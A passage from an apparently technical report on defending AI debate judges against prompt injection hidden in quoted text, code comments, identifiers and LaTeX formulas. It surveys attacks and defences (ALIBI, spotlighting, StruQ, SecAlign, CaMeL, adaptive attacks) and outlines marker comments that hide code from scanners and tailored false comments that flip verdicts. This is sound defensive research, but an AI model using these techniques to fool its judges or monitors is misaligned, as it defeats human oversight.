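| String literal | Only if the program never uses the text | The text is a file name, a unit or a database query |
| Identifier | Usually, by renaming every occurrence | The name is misleading or undefined |

Renaming can sometimes break code. Renaming `log` would break the cooling program, because that name belongs to a library function. Renaming the parameter `room` would break any other code that passes it by name, as in `room=20`.

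Some code comments are commands to other programs. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 tools that use language models to look for security flaws. One of them, Cisco's ai-deep-sast, runs a pattern-matching program called Semgrep, which skips any line that carries a certain marker comment. The tool flagged a dangerous line of code but missed the same line with the marker added, and its reports did not show that a line had been skipped. No language model is fooled in this case, because Semgrep is what obeys the marker. An operator who gives the judge the output of such a program should set the program to ignore these markers, or a debater could use them to hide code from the check.

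### False claims in comments

The closest evidence on code exempt from rewriting comes from vulnerability detectors, which use language models to decide whether a program contains a security flaw. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested whether comments alone could reverse that decision.

The researchers turned 184 real, already fixed flaws in C and C++ software into coding tasks. For each task, an attacking model wrote new code containing a null-pointer dereference, a bug in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. The code had to build and pass any available tests, and a separate model had to confirm the flaw. These checks left 125 cases.

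The attacking model then read the detector's explanation of the flaw and wrote comments that contradicted it. It used ten styles, including a short note, a step-by-step security analysis and a fake report from a testing tool. If none worked, it revised all ten for up to five rounds, which allowed 60 comments per program. An attack succeeded if any of them changed the verdict from vulnerable to safe. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted only programs that the detector had correctly flagged without the comment, so each success is a verdict flip. They also tried one fixed comment, which simply stated that the pointer was not empty:

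| Detector | Design | Fixed comment | Tailored comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Specialised model with 4 billion parameters | 10.5% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R | Specialised model with 7 billion parameters | 6.3% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini with a search of past flaws | 2.6% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial | Several GPT-4o agents that debate | 17.3% | 100% |

The high rates depend on seeing the detector's reasoning and on many attempts, which only a debater in training is likely to get. The detectors also use small or old models.

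Wu and Nita-Rotaru describe the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the comments they print contain false claims rather than instructions. One comment, for example, falsely credits a real analysis tool with proving that the pointer is safe.

VulTrial is the detector most like a debate. One agent looks for flaws, another defends the code, and a review board decides. In 70% of the successful attacks, the agent looking for flaws accepted the false comment itself, and in the rest it objected but lost. An opponent that reads the same comment as the judge may therefore offer little protection, although VulTrial's agents all used one model and were not trained to win.

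Comments were much less effective in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026), which tested how well eight models found flaws in 100 code samples. The samples were shown with different kinds of comment, including false claims that a security team had approved the code. Over 9,366 trials, the misleading comments had only small effects on accuracy, none statistically significant. This fits the weak results for ALIBI's fixed comment and suggests that tailoring makes most of the difference. In Evron's small test of a current model, a scanner called RepoAudit, running on GPT-6 Astra, dropped a real flaw because of a planted safety comment in one of three runs.

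Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tested four defences:

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Tell the detector not to trust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Tell it to analyse the code first, then the comments | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Analyse the code without comments in a separate call | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
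| Filter out comments that the code cannot confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Instructions helped only Vul-RAG. The other detectors often labeled a comment untrusted and then treated its claim as true anyway. A separate analysis of the code without comments fully protected VulnLLM-R but gave almost no protection to VulTrial, whose later agents could overturn the result.

The filter's results look best, but its test was easier. In the other rows, the attacker could adapt its comments to the defence. For the filter, Wu and Nita-Rotaru reused comments written for the undefended detectors and measured how many got past the filter. Like the rewriter, the filter is a language model that an attacker could try to mislead.

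A parser could delete every comment regardless of its content. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject this option because comments help detectors find flaws. Deleting comments would probably do less harm in a debate, where a debater can explain the code in prose that goes through the rewriter.

### Commands in strings and comments

String literals are harder to remove, because the program may need them. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Crawford and McClure (2026) put injected text into strings in 20 small C programs, and an AI agent then analysed the compiled programs. The text imitated a break in the agent's conversation, told the agent to disregard the real analysis and supplied a false one.

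A simple filter looked for the angle brackets that usually surround conversation markers. When Crawford and McClure replaced them with square brackets, the filter detected none of the 20 attacks. Eight of the attacks still worked on Qwen3-8B, and ten worked on a model with 120 billion parameters. The one attack they print is more than a thousand characters long, so a length limit would have been a better defence than the filter.

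They also evaded a detector that read a list of the program's strings. Ending a string with a certain non-printing character kept it off that list, but the agent still received the string in the reconstructed code. An operator should therefore run every check on the exact text that the judge will read.

The danger also exists outside experiments. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes real scripts, found in March 2026, that contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the company's AI detectors. In the tests that followed, file size had a stronger effect on detection than the wording of the comments, according to SecurityBrief. Models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes. This is another reason to limit the size of exempt code, though debate evidence should rarely approach that size.

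Student programs are closer to debate evidence because a model grades them. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) assembled about 25,000 submissions and adapted more than twenty kinds of attack to them. It describes how instructions in code, comments or metadata can lead a grader to give a wrong solution high marks.

### Misleading names and familiar code

Deleting comments and strings would not remove every influence on the judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested models as judges of code that looked different but did the same thing. Longer variable names made the models more likely to call a program correct, whether or not it was, and so did comments that praised the code or claimed authority for it. The effects appeared in all five programming languages tested, and larger models were not reliably more resistant. This is direct evidence about judges, but it concerns bias and false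 claims, not injected commands.

Code can also mislead without any words. In *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) made small changes to common functions. In one example, a function that seems to recognise every vowel leaves out the lower-case "u". The attacker then makes another part of the program depend on the result. A model that assumes the function works as usual will misread what the program does.

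In the main test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted the output of 50 short Python programs with an average accuracy of 89.1%. Adding ordinary versions of ten common functions lowered accuracy only to 86.3%, but adding the altered versions lowered it to 16.7%. The average was still 16.7% when the models received a detailed warning about the attack.

Renaming identifiers did not help much either. When Bernstein and colleagues replaced them with random strings, accuracy on the altered code rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%. (They call this measure the attack success rate, but the numbers make sense only if it counts correct answers.) Accuracy on the ordinary versions fell by about as much, from 95.2% to 87.6%.

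More recent models did better. OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised most of the altered functions, although one function still cut their average accuracy from 100% to 13%. Bernstein and colleagues did not test these models systematically, and all three are now old.

In the cooling debate, the side defending the laboratory could submit a "corrected" program that appears to discard early readings but checks for `6` seconds instead of `60`. The code contains no instructions to the judge and no false sentence, so a filter for suspicious text would find nothing. Running the code would expose the error at once. This should be practical in a debate, which usually depends on a few short functions, although Bernstein and colleagues consider running code too slow and difficult for large collections of software.

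### Locating suspect parts automatically

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built a tool that looks for attacks in comments, strings, identifiers and blocks of code that barely affect the rest of the program. A parser finds these parts, and three tests examine them:

1. Fixed rules look for suspicious phrases, invisible characters and conspicuous code that the program never reaches.
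2. A small language model measures how unpredictable each part is. Scoring the parts separately stops a short attack from disappearing in the average for a long file.
3. The same model answers the question with and without the part. If the answer changes a lot, the part is suspect.

The score in the last test is:

$$s(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi(X),\ \pi(X^{(n)})\big)$$

Here $X$ is the model's whole input, and $X^{(n)}$ is that input with part $n$ removed or replaced by something neutral. $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible answer, such as "safe" or "vulnerable". JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same.

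Cheng and colleagues report that the tool had an average F1 score of 0.80 across six kinds of attack. F1 combines the share of flagged parts that were malicious with the share of malicious parts that the tool flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The tool did best on two attacks that use optimised strings (0.90 and 0.85). It scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on misleading names, decoy code and disguised logic. None of the six attacks is simply a readable order to the model, so the average does not measure how well the tool would catch one.

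Cleaning the suspect parts reduced attack success on three commercial models from 18–27% to 6–8%. But it also lowered the share of correct solutions on one set of harmless programming problems by 6.2 percentage points.

Attackers who knew the tool's design did better, most of all when they repeated the malicious part in several places so that removing any one copy changed little. This lowered a detection score from 0.82 to 0.62. The score is labelled F1 in the paper's text but AUROC in its table, which is a different measure of how well a detector separates malicious parts from harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the tool does not fully handle attacks spread over many files. A debater could similarly spread copies over several turns.

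The last of the three tests has a more basic problem in a debate, where evidence is supposed to change the verdict. If the comment about the logger is true, removing it should make a large difference, so the tool would flag it. The score could help an operator decide which comments to inspect, but it should not trigger automatic deletion.

### What a formula can hide

People usually type formulas in LaTeX, a language that describes how a page should look. Its source can contain words that never appear on the page:

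| In the LaTeX source | On the printed page |
|---|---|
| Anything after a percent sign on the same line | Nothing |
| Words inside `\phantom{}` | Blank space |
| Words coloured white | Nothing visible on white paper |
| Words inside `\text{}` | The words |

A debater can also define new commands that make one symbol in the source print as another. If the judge receives the source, it reads all of this as text, but an opponent or auditor who looks only at the printed formula would miss the hidden part.

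Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested hidden text in exam papers made with LaTeX. Each PDF began with an instruction to give a particular answer and contained one or two simple questions, such as the value of 1+2. The instruction usually misled GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 when it was in black, but consistently misled only GPT-4o when it was in white. Three reasoning models almost always answered correctly despite the white text. The experiment used only four sets of questions, so it cannot give reliable success rates.

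A judge that receives LaTeX source can still read text colored white, so the black-text results are the better guide to how it would respond.

An injected instruction can change a grade by a large amount. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added an instruction to each of 100 ninth-grade essays graded by GPT-4.1. The marks rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least two points. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

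Both experiments used commands, but neither put them inside a formula. The results show that models can obey instructions in documents they are supposed to assess, but not whether putting those instructions in a formula would make them more or less effective.

Formal notation can also express false claims. In one example from *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), a proposed software change removed a protection against unauthorised access. The proposal included a set-theory proof that the resulting attack was "mathematically impossible", and the AI reviewer gave the change full marks for security. The example does not show whether the notation affected the score, because there was no version with the same claim in plain words. A parser would have accepted the proof if its symbols were well formed, because parsers check a formula's grammar, not whether it describes the real program.

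The operator can pass a formula to the judge in three ways:

| What the judge receives | Hidden text | Visible words | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source as typed | Reaches the judge | Reach the judge | None to honest notation |
| A new formula printed from a parsed expression | Removed | Rejected unless permitted | The parser may reject unusual notation |
| An image made by the operator | Mostly removed | Reach the judge | The judge may misread small symbols |

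Guo and colleagues offer slight evidence that giving the judge an image protects against hidden text. They showed the models screenshots of two files, and none of the models could detect the white text. The parsed expression gives stronger protection because it also excludes visible sentences. The program builds the judge's copy from permitted symbols and operations, which leaves out comments, colours and spacing commands.

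### The checks applied to the cooling debate

Deleting the comment about the logger removes a possible attack, but it may also remove the laboratory's best defence. How to handle the comment depends on who wrote it. If it comes from the laboratory's stored program, the pipeline can treat it as a quotation and check it against that program. If a debater added it, it is part of that debater's argument and should go to the rewriter as prose. In either case, the pipeline should leave a blank line where the comment was, so that line references still work.

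A program can also rename the identifiers mechanically. The result still does the same calculation:

```
def f1(x1, x2):
    x3, x4 = x1[0]
    x5, x6 = x1[-1]
    x7 = (x6 - x2) / (x4 - x2)
    x8 = -log(x7) / (x5 - x3)
    return x8
```

This is much harder for the judge to follow, because the names no longer indicate that `x3` is a time and `x4` a temperature, or that `x8` corresponds to $k$ in the formula. The pipeline also has to make the same replacements in the prose, or the debater's references to `room` will make no sense.

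If the laboratory had called its first temperature `first_valid`, the name would be evidence that somebody thought the reading had passed a check. Renaming would hide this from the judge, so the debater should be able to quote the original name from the stored program. Renaming can also make a bug visible. If one occurrence of `room` contained a look-alike letter, it would get a different replacement from the others.

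Renaming probably does more harm than good in code this short and plain. The operator could limit it to names that are unusually long or contain claims, such as `verified_correct`. This is a practical compromise whose success rate has not been measured.

Running the code gives the judge better evidence about the complaint. The six lines need `log` from Python's math library, which the operator has to supply. A parser can first confirm that the function contains only arithmetic, list access and that one library call. Such a function cannot open files or connect to the internet. More complicated code needs an isolated computer with limits on time and memory, and some code will be too risky or incomplete to run.

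Suppose the room is at 20 degrees. The sensor shows 50 degrees at the start, while it is still warming up, then 60 degrees after 90 seconds and 30 degrees after 390 seconds. With all three readings, the program uses the first and the last:

$$k = -\frac{\ln\left(\frac{30-20}{50-20}\right)}{390-0} \approx 0.0028$$

Without the early reading, it returns:

$$k = -\frac{\ln\left(\frac{30-20}{60-20}\right)}{390-90} \approx 0.0046$$

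The early reading makes the estimate about 39% too low, which confirms that the program uses an invalid reading if it receives one. The laboratory may never have given it one, though, because the logger may really have dropped the first minute. Only the laboratory's data or the logger itself could show whether it did. Both debaters should be able to choose test readings, since either could pick numbers that make the program look better or worse than it is.

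The formula needs a short list of permitted symbols: $T$, $T_0$, $R$, $k$, $t$ and $e$. The operator must also specify that $T(t)$ means the temperature at time $t$, not $T$ multiplied by $t$, and that $e$ is the mathematical constant. The parser can then check whether the program matches the formula. Applying the formula at two times, $t_0$ and $t_1$, and dividing one result by the other gives:

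$$\frac{T(t_1)-R}{T(t_0)-R} = e^{-k(t_1-t_0)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $k$ gives the calculation in lines 4 and 5 of the program. The code therefore implements the formula correctly, and the dispute is only about which readings to use in it.

Parsing loses little here besides a spacing command before the $e$. It would lose more if the debater had written "valid only after 60 seconds" as a text label inside the formula. That condition matters to the argument, so the pipeline should return the formula to the debater with a request to put the condition in prose. The rewriter could then change the condition's wording, but the program can at least check that the number 60 remains.

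## Marking and quarantining exempt spans

Some dangerous text passes every check described so far. A genuine quotation from the instrument's manual may read as an order to a language model, and a variable name in valid code can hold an optimised string. The operator can mark such a span by labelling or transforming it so that the judge can recognise it as untrusted data. The operator can also quarantine the span by having a separate component read it and pass only a restricted result to the judge. Marking stops many attacks that weren't designed to defeat it, but far fewer when attackers can test their attacks against it. Quarantine keeps the attacker's words away from the judge, but they may still mislead the component that reads them.

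### Delimiters, datamarking and encoding

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three kinds of mark. In each case, the prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text:

- Delimiters stand before and after the text.
- Datamarking spreads a special character through the text, for instance in place of every space.
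- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which writes any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read base64 directly.

The start of the manual's rule would reach the judge in one of these forms:

| Mark | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| None | `Operators must discard every reading` |
| Delimiters | `[K7Q2] Operators must discard every reading [/K7Q2]` |
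| Datamarking | `Operators^must^discard^every^reading` |
| Encoding | `T3BlcmF0b3JzIG11c3QgZGlzY2FyZCBldmVyeSByZWFkaW5n` |

An attacker who knows a fixed delimiter can type it into the text and make the data appear to end early. Hines and colleagues recommend datamarking or encoding instead, and suggest changing the marker before each call. A random marker of $k$ characters from a set of $N$ has $N^k$ possible values. The identifiers in the cooling example have four characters drawn from 36 letters and digits, so there are $36^4$, or about 1.7 million, possible identifiers, and a debater has almost no chance of guessing one.

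The tests used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply only with a particular keyword. Without marks, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction in at least half of the summarising tests. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

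These results are weak evidence about a debate. The models date from 2023, and nobody adapted the attacks to the marks. Hines and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. Their measure would miss an attack that made a judge choose the wrong side while still discussing both arguments sensibly.

Datamarking did not hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four language benchmarks, but Hines and colleagues warn that it may not suit code. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program, and the caret is an operator. Encoding preserves every character, but it would lengthen the cooling program from 177 characters to 236 and require the judge to decode the text correctly. GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse on encoded text, sometimes misreading it or inventing parts, while GPT-4 performed well on most tasks. If the judge lost the formula's minus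 sign while decoding, encoding would cause the error that the exemption is meant to prevent.

If the spans are encoded with ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, an attacker can write nonsense that the encoding turns into a readable order. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which is easy to reverse, although they describe it as one-way. An attacker could look for input whose base64 form spells out words, but most such input would contain unusual characters, which a parser could reject.

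Datamarking may work partly by damaging the attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues inserted a marker every eight characters into emails that Gemini had to summarise. They concluded that the marker helped mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens, and that it mostly preserved the quality of the summaries. Marks inside words could therefore disrupt an optimised string as well as a command, but the judge would have to read `cooling_^rate` as one name.

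The available evidence on judges covers only delimiters, which did not reduce attack success in the translation tests by Li, Xu and colleagues. Delimiters did help the agents in INFUSE.

### Models trained to separate instructions from data

A model prompted to ignore instructions in marked text may still follow them, but training can make this less likely. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combined such training with delimiters made of reserved tokens that a user cannot type. A program repeatedly deletes any text that would produce these tokens until none is left.

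Half of the training examples contained no attack. Most of the rest had an extra instruction in the data, often after a fake reply and fake delimiters that made the original task look finished. The correct answer always addressed the original task. Chen, Piet and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen word:

| Attack | Llama-7B, before and after | Mistral-7B, before and after |
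|---|---|---|
| Order behind a copy of the usual delimiters | 96%, 0% | 96%, 0% |
| Order behind the best near-copy | 96%, 1% | 96%, 1% |
| TAP, an automated search for attacks in ordinary language | 97%, 9% | 100%, 36% |
| GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimise a suffix | 97%, 58% | 99%, 56% |

An unpredictable delimiter isn't enough. Before training, the models obeyed an order that came after a near-copy of the delimiter just as often as one that came after an exact copy. A debater who can't guess `K7Q2` could still write something that looks like the end of a quotation.

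StruQ's filter also deletes every pair of hash signs from the data. Programmers sometimes start comments with two hash signs, so an operator would have to change this rule before using the filter on exempt code.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the operator asks for a recipe and the data is the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training minimises this quantity:

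$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p(w)}{p(l)} - \log\frac{q(w)}{q(l)}$$

Here $w$ is the preferred answer to the input with the injection, and $l$ is the rejected one. $p$ is an answer's probability under the model in training, and $q$ is its probability under the original model. $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model in training must stay to the original. As the model in training comes to favour the recipe over the yoga answer more strongly than the original did, $m$ rises and the whole quantity falls.

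*SecAlign* reports that the strongest attack it tested succeeded only 8% of the time on Llama-3-8B after training. However, its training examples always put the injection last, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, payments and similar tasks, the training cut the share of tasks Llama-3.3-70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. A judge trained this way might ignore judging instructions that an operator repeated after the arguments.

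Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections first and uses the model's own answers as training examples. With those changes, the 70-billion-parameter model lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight tests of ordinary ability. Attack success fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, a benchmark of ordinary instructions with injections in the data. Optimised suffixes were harder to stop, with success falling from 87.0% to 20.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 98.1% to 47.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

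An independent test also favoured this kind of training. Nguyen and colleagues replaced ordinary Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions in INFUSE and ran each on the same 400 combinations of attack and task:

| Model | Ordinary version | Meta-SecAlign version | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

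Both differences are well outside the margin of error, but the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to the trained models.

The training could also help the rewriter, which often has to restate a sentence such as "Operators must discard every reading" without treating it as an instruction. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked models to paraphrase commands without carrying them out. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. An error rate of about a fifth is still too high for a rewriter that handles evidence.

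Good results for agents may not hold for judges. GPT-5 followed injections in only 0.2% of AgentDojo's tests but in 52.6% of SEP's, and Gemini 3 Pro followed them in 2.3% and 74.6%. Judging is more like SEP's text tasks than like AgentDojo's tasks, such as booking a meeting or sending a payment. Li, Xu and colleagues ran the one direct test on judges, in which an adapted version of StruQ helped only slightly.

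### Attackers who practise against the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. In their search-based attack, a language model suggests changes to a pool of attacks, and a program scores the new versions on the defended system and keeps the best. Another method uses the scores to train the attacking model itself. Their results for the defences closest to marking were:

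| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Repeating the user's task after the data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | At most 2% for hand-written attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |

Human participants in an online competition of more than 500 people also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on the repeated task.

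Nasr and colleagues' spotlighting result confirms that delimiters are weak, but it doesn't clearly apply to datamarking or encoding. They describe spotlighting as putting special delimiters around trusted text, whereas Hines and colleagues marked the untrusted text. In *Robustness via Referencing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also treat spotlighting as setting off the data with special tokens. In their tests on three small models, even fixed attacks succeeded 24% to 86% of the time against spotlighting, compared with 1% to 30% against StruQ.

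Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could fail, rather than how long it would last. A debater with only a few attempts would do worse than these attackers. A debater in training is much more like them, though it can also earn its reward by arguing well.

Many of the successful attacks did not tell the model to ignore its task. One attack got past a defence that repeats the user's task by presenting the harmful action as a step the user's request required. Another attack targeted a defence that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret phrase after reading the data. The defended model had to label a text's sentiment, but the attack redefined the task as spam detection and kept sentiment as a supporting clue. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

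The equivalent in the cooling debate would be a code comment that defines a "correct" program as one that runs without errors. The judge could follow its own instructions faithfully and still answer the wrong question. Labeling the comment "do not obey this text" gives little protection, because the comment looks like part of the argument about what the question means.

Chen, Li and colleagues' own defence has a similar weakness. It numbers every line of the input, has the model output the number of the line whose instruction it is following, and discards any answer not attributed to the operator's line. Fixed attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on the three small models. But a judge influenced by the comment would still attribute its task to the operator's line, so the filter would keep its verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues assumed that attackers who write their attacks by hand know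 nothing about the defence.

### Why a label does little against an optimised string

A label or the right training can make a model less likely to obey a command it reads, while still letting it use the command as evidence, as it should with the manual's rule.

An optimised string affects the verdict when the judge reads its tokens, even if the judge obeys no instructions in the span. The judge has to read the span to weigh it. Telling the judge to ignore the string would help only if the judge could separate it from the evidence. If the string is a variable name in the cooling program, the judge needs that name to follow the calculation.

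SecAlign's training has the same gap. Its rejected answers always respond to a different task, such as the question about yoga. A string that makes the judge pick the wrong debater still produces an answer to the right task, so the training examples contain nothing like it.

The results for optimised suffixes fit this explanation, but they don't prove it. StruQ reduced the success rate of hand-written attacks to 2% or less, but optimised attacks still succeeded 56% to 58% of the time. In those tests, the suffix came after a readable instruction and made the model more likely to obey it. None of these studies tested a string that changes a verdict without any instruction, so the success rate of an attack such as JudgeDeceiver may be higher or lower.

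An operator could adapt the training by showing the judge the same debate with and without an optimised string and teaching it to prefer the verdict it gave without the string. Li, Wu and Liu did something similar when they trained a judge to reject strings that had fooled it. The operator would need a supply of strings from the latest search methods, and a debater in training could still find others.

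Unlike delimiters, datamarking and encoding change the tokens that the judge reads, so a string optimised on plain text may fail once the program has encoded it. An attacker who knows the encoding can include it in the search, but randomly placed marks would be harder to plan for because the string would have to work wherever they fell. These expectations are reasonable but not based on measurements.

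### Keeping the text from the judge

The idea of quarantine comes from agent design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a name, much like a placeholder, but cannot read it.

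In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against fixed rules. An injection might change the text of an email but could not send it to a new address. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed a comparable number of tasks.

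CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a simpler language, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where data can go. A debate pipeline could be simpler still, since a fixed list of questions can replace the plan.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a control based on CaMeL in INFUSE and found no distinguishable effect on attack success. Across five models, with 200 attack-task combinations per model, the success rate changed by between −3.5 and +4.2 percentage points. A second control, based on Progent, also failed to reduce attack success. The only clear change was an increase from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent.

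INFUSE's agents act by typing into a shell, a program that runs text commands. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to rebuild all of CaMeL for that setting. Their version blocks commands that break a fixed policy, but it has no quarantined model. The agent still reads every poisoned file, so the experiment doesn't test quarantine. They caution that their conclusion covers only this shell adaptation, not every version of CaMeL or Progent.

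The measure of success may also have hidden some of the benefit, because under INFUSE's definition an agent that tried to run a forbidden command could count as compromised even if the control blocked it.

A debate judge has no tools to block, so only CaMeL's separation of readers is useful. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) make this limit explicit for agents in *SPILLWAY*. Their system uses fixed rules to decide where an agent may send an email or payment. It treats structured fields, such as an email's sender, as trusted, and addresses that appear only in free text as untrusted. Under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action went to an attacker's target in any of 12 combinations of model and task suite. But the guarantee covers only where an action goes, not whether injected text affects the agent's answer, so it would not protect a judge's verdict.

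In a debate, trusting structured fields is also a problem because the debater may have filled them in. The pipeline should trust only values it produced itself, such as the page where it found a quotation or the number a program returned in a test.

### A quarantined reader in the cooling debate

The pipeline already has most of what it needs for quarantine. After the rewriter has finished, the program can leave the placeholders where they are instead of putting the exact text back. The judge then reads `QUOTE-K7Q2` along with answers to questions about the quotation:

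| Question | What the reader sees | Permitted answers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does `QUOTE-K7Q2` rule out readings from the first minute? | The quotation | Yes, no, unclear | Yes |
| Does `CODE-M4XD` use the first reading in its list, however early it came? | The program | Yes, no, unclear | Yes |
| Does `CODE-M4XD` follow `FORMULA-T9RB`? | The program and the formula | Yes, no, unclear | Yes |

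A program must enforce the format by discarding anything other than one of the three answers and reporting that there is no answer. The reader cannot add an explanation or quote the span, because either would give the attacker a way to send text to the judge. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the reader, so that an instruction in the quotation cannot affect the answers about the code.

With three questions and three permitted answers to each, the reader can send only $3^3 = 27$ different reports, none of which contains an order or an optimised string. But an attacker who can change "yes" to "no" in the second row doesn't need to send the judge an order.

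That risk is serious because judges already give answers in fixed formats. JudgeDeceiver fooled judges that could only choose between two answers. A quarantined reader is much like another judge that answers a narrower question. Suppose the judge always accepts the reader's answer and that answer decides the debate. An attack that fools the reader 30% of the time then still flips the verdict 30% of the time.

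The gain has to come from asking a narrower question. What one line of code does has a checkable answer, whereas "who won?" may not. The operator can put the same question to readers from different model families, or use a reader trained to resist prompt injection, such as Meta-SecAlign. The opposing debater, who can see the original span, can also point out a wrong answer. If the readers disagree, the program should report "unclear" rather than show the judge the span, because otherwise a debater could get its text through by confusing one reader.

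A conventional program is a better reader than a language model for any question it can answer. Running the cooling code with and without the early reading gives two different estimates, and comments in the code can't change them. The pipeline should accept only a number from this test, because code can also print text. A parser can answer the third question by comparing the program with the formula, so only the first question needs a language model.

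### What each method costs

Quarantine can hide evidence that nobody asked about. None of the three questions would reveal the laboratory's comment about the logger, for example, so the judge could rule against the laboratory without knowing its best defence. Both debaters should therefore be able to propose questions. The judge reads these questions too, so they have to pass through the rewriter and receive the same checks as any other prose.

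The table compares the methods for the cooling debate. The entries for optimised strings are partly inferences, since no study tested them inside a quotation or program that a judge had to assess:

| Method | Order in a span | Optimised string in a span | Evidence lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random delimiters | Weak protection | Almost none | None | A few extra tokens |
| Datamarking | Good against simple attacks | May break the string | Spacing, and the clarity of code | More tokens |
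| Encoding | Good against simple attacks | Changes the string's tokens | Whatever the judge decodes wrongly | About a third more characters and a capable judge |
| Trained judge | Good against fixed attacks, poor against adaptive ones | Partial protection | Little in the published tests | Access to the model's weights, and training |
| Quarantined model | The order cannot reach the judge but may change an answer | The same | Exact wording and anything nobody asks about | At least one extra model call per question |
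| Program as reader | Very strong for what the program can compute | Very strong for what the program can compute | Meaning, intention and context | Writing and maintaining the tests |

The operator can use a different method for each exempt span. The test result is the most reliable evidence about the cooling program, so the judge may not need to see the code. The judge can read the formula as a new expression built from permitted symbols. The quotation is short and comes from a stored manual, so the operator can check it before the debate, then show it to a trained judge between random delimiters.

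Sometimes the judge has to see the exact words. If the debaters disagree about whether "must discard" allows exceptions, a reader's "yes" or "no" would settle the debate in the judge's place. The same is true when they disagree about whether a variable name is misleading, a proof is clear or a web page contains a prompt injection.

In those cases the operator can mark the disputed words and show only those. The judge doesn't need all six lines of code to decide whether `first_valid` is a misleading name. The operator should decide before the debate which kinds of dispute justify showing a span. If a debater could release a span just by claiming that its exact wording matters, an attacker would make that claim every time.

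## Testing whether exempt spans can change the verdict

An operator choosing between marking and quarantine has no direct measurements to use. An experiment could provide them by running the same debates through versions of the pipeline that differ only in how they treat quotations, code and formulas. The debates need known answers so that the tester can tell whether a changed verdict is a correction.

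### Five versions of one pipeline

| Arm | Prose | Quotations, code and formulas |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | As written | As written |
| Full rewriting | Reworded | Reworded |
| Exemptions | Reworded | Exact |
| Exemptions with marking | Reworded | Encoded, or exact between random delimiters |
| Exemptions with quarantine | Reworded | Hidden; the judge reads a separate model's answers about them |

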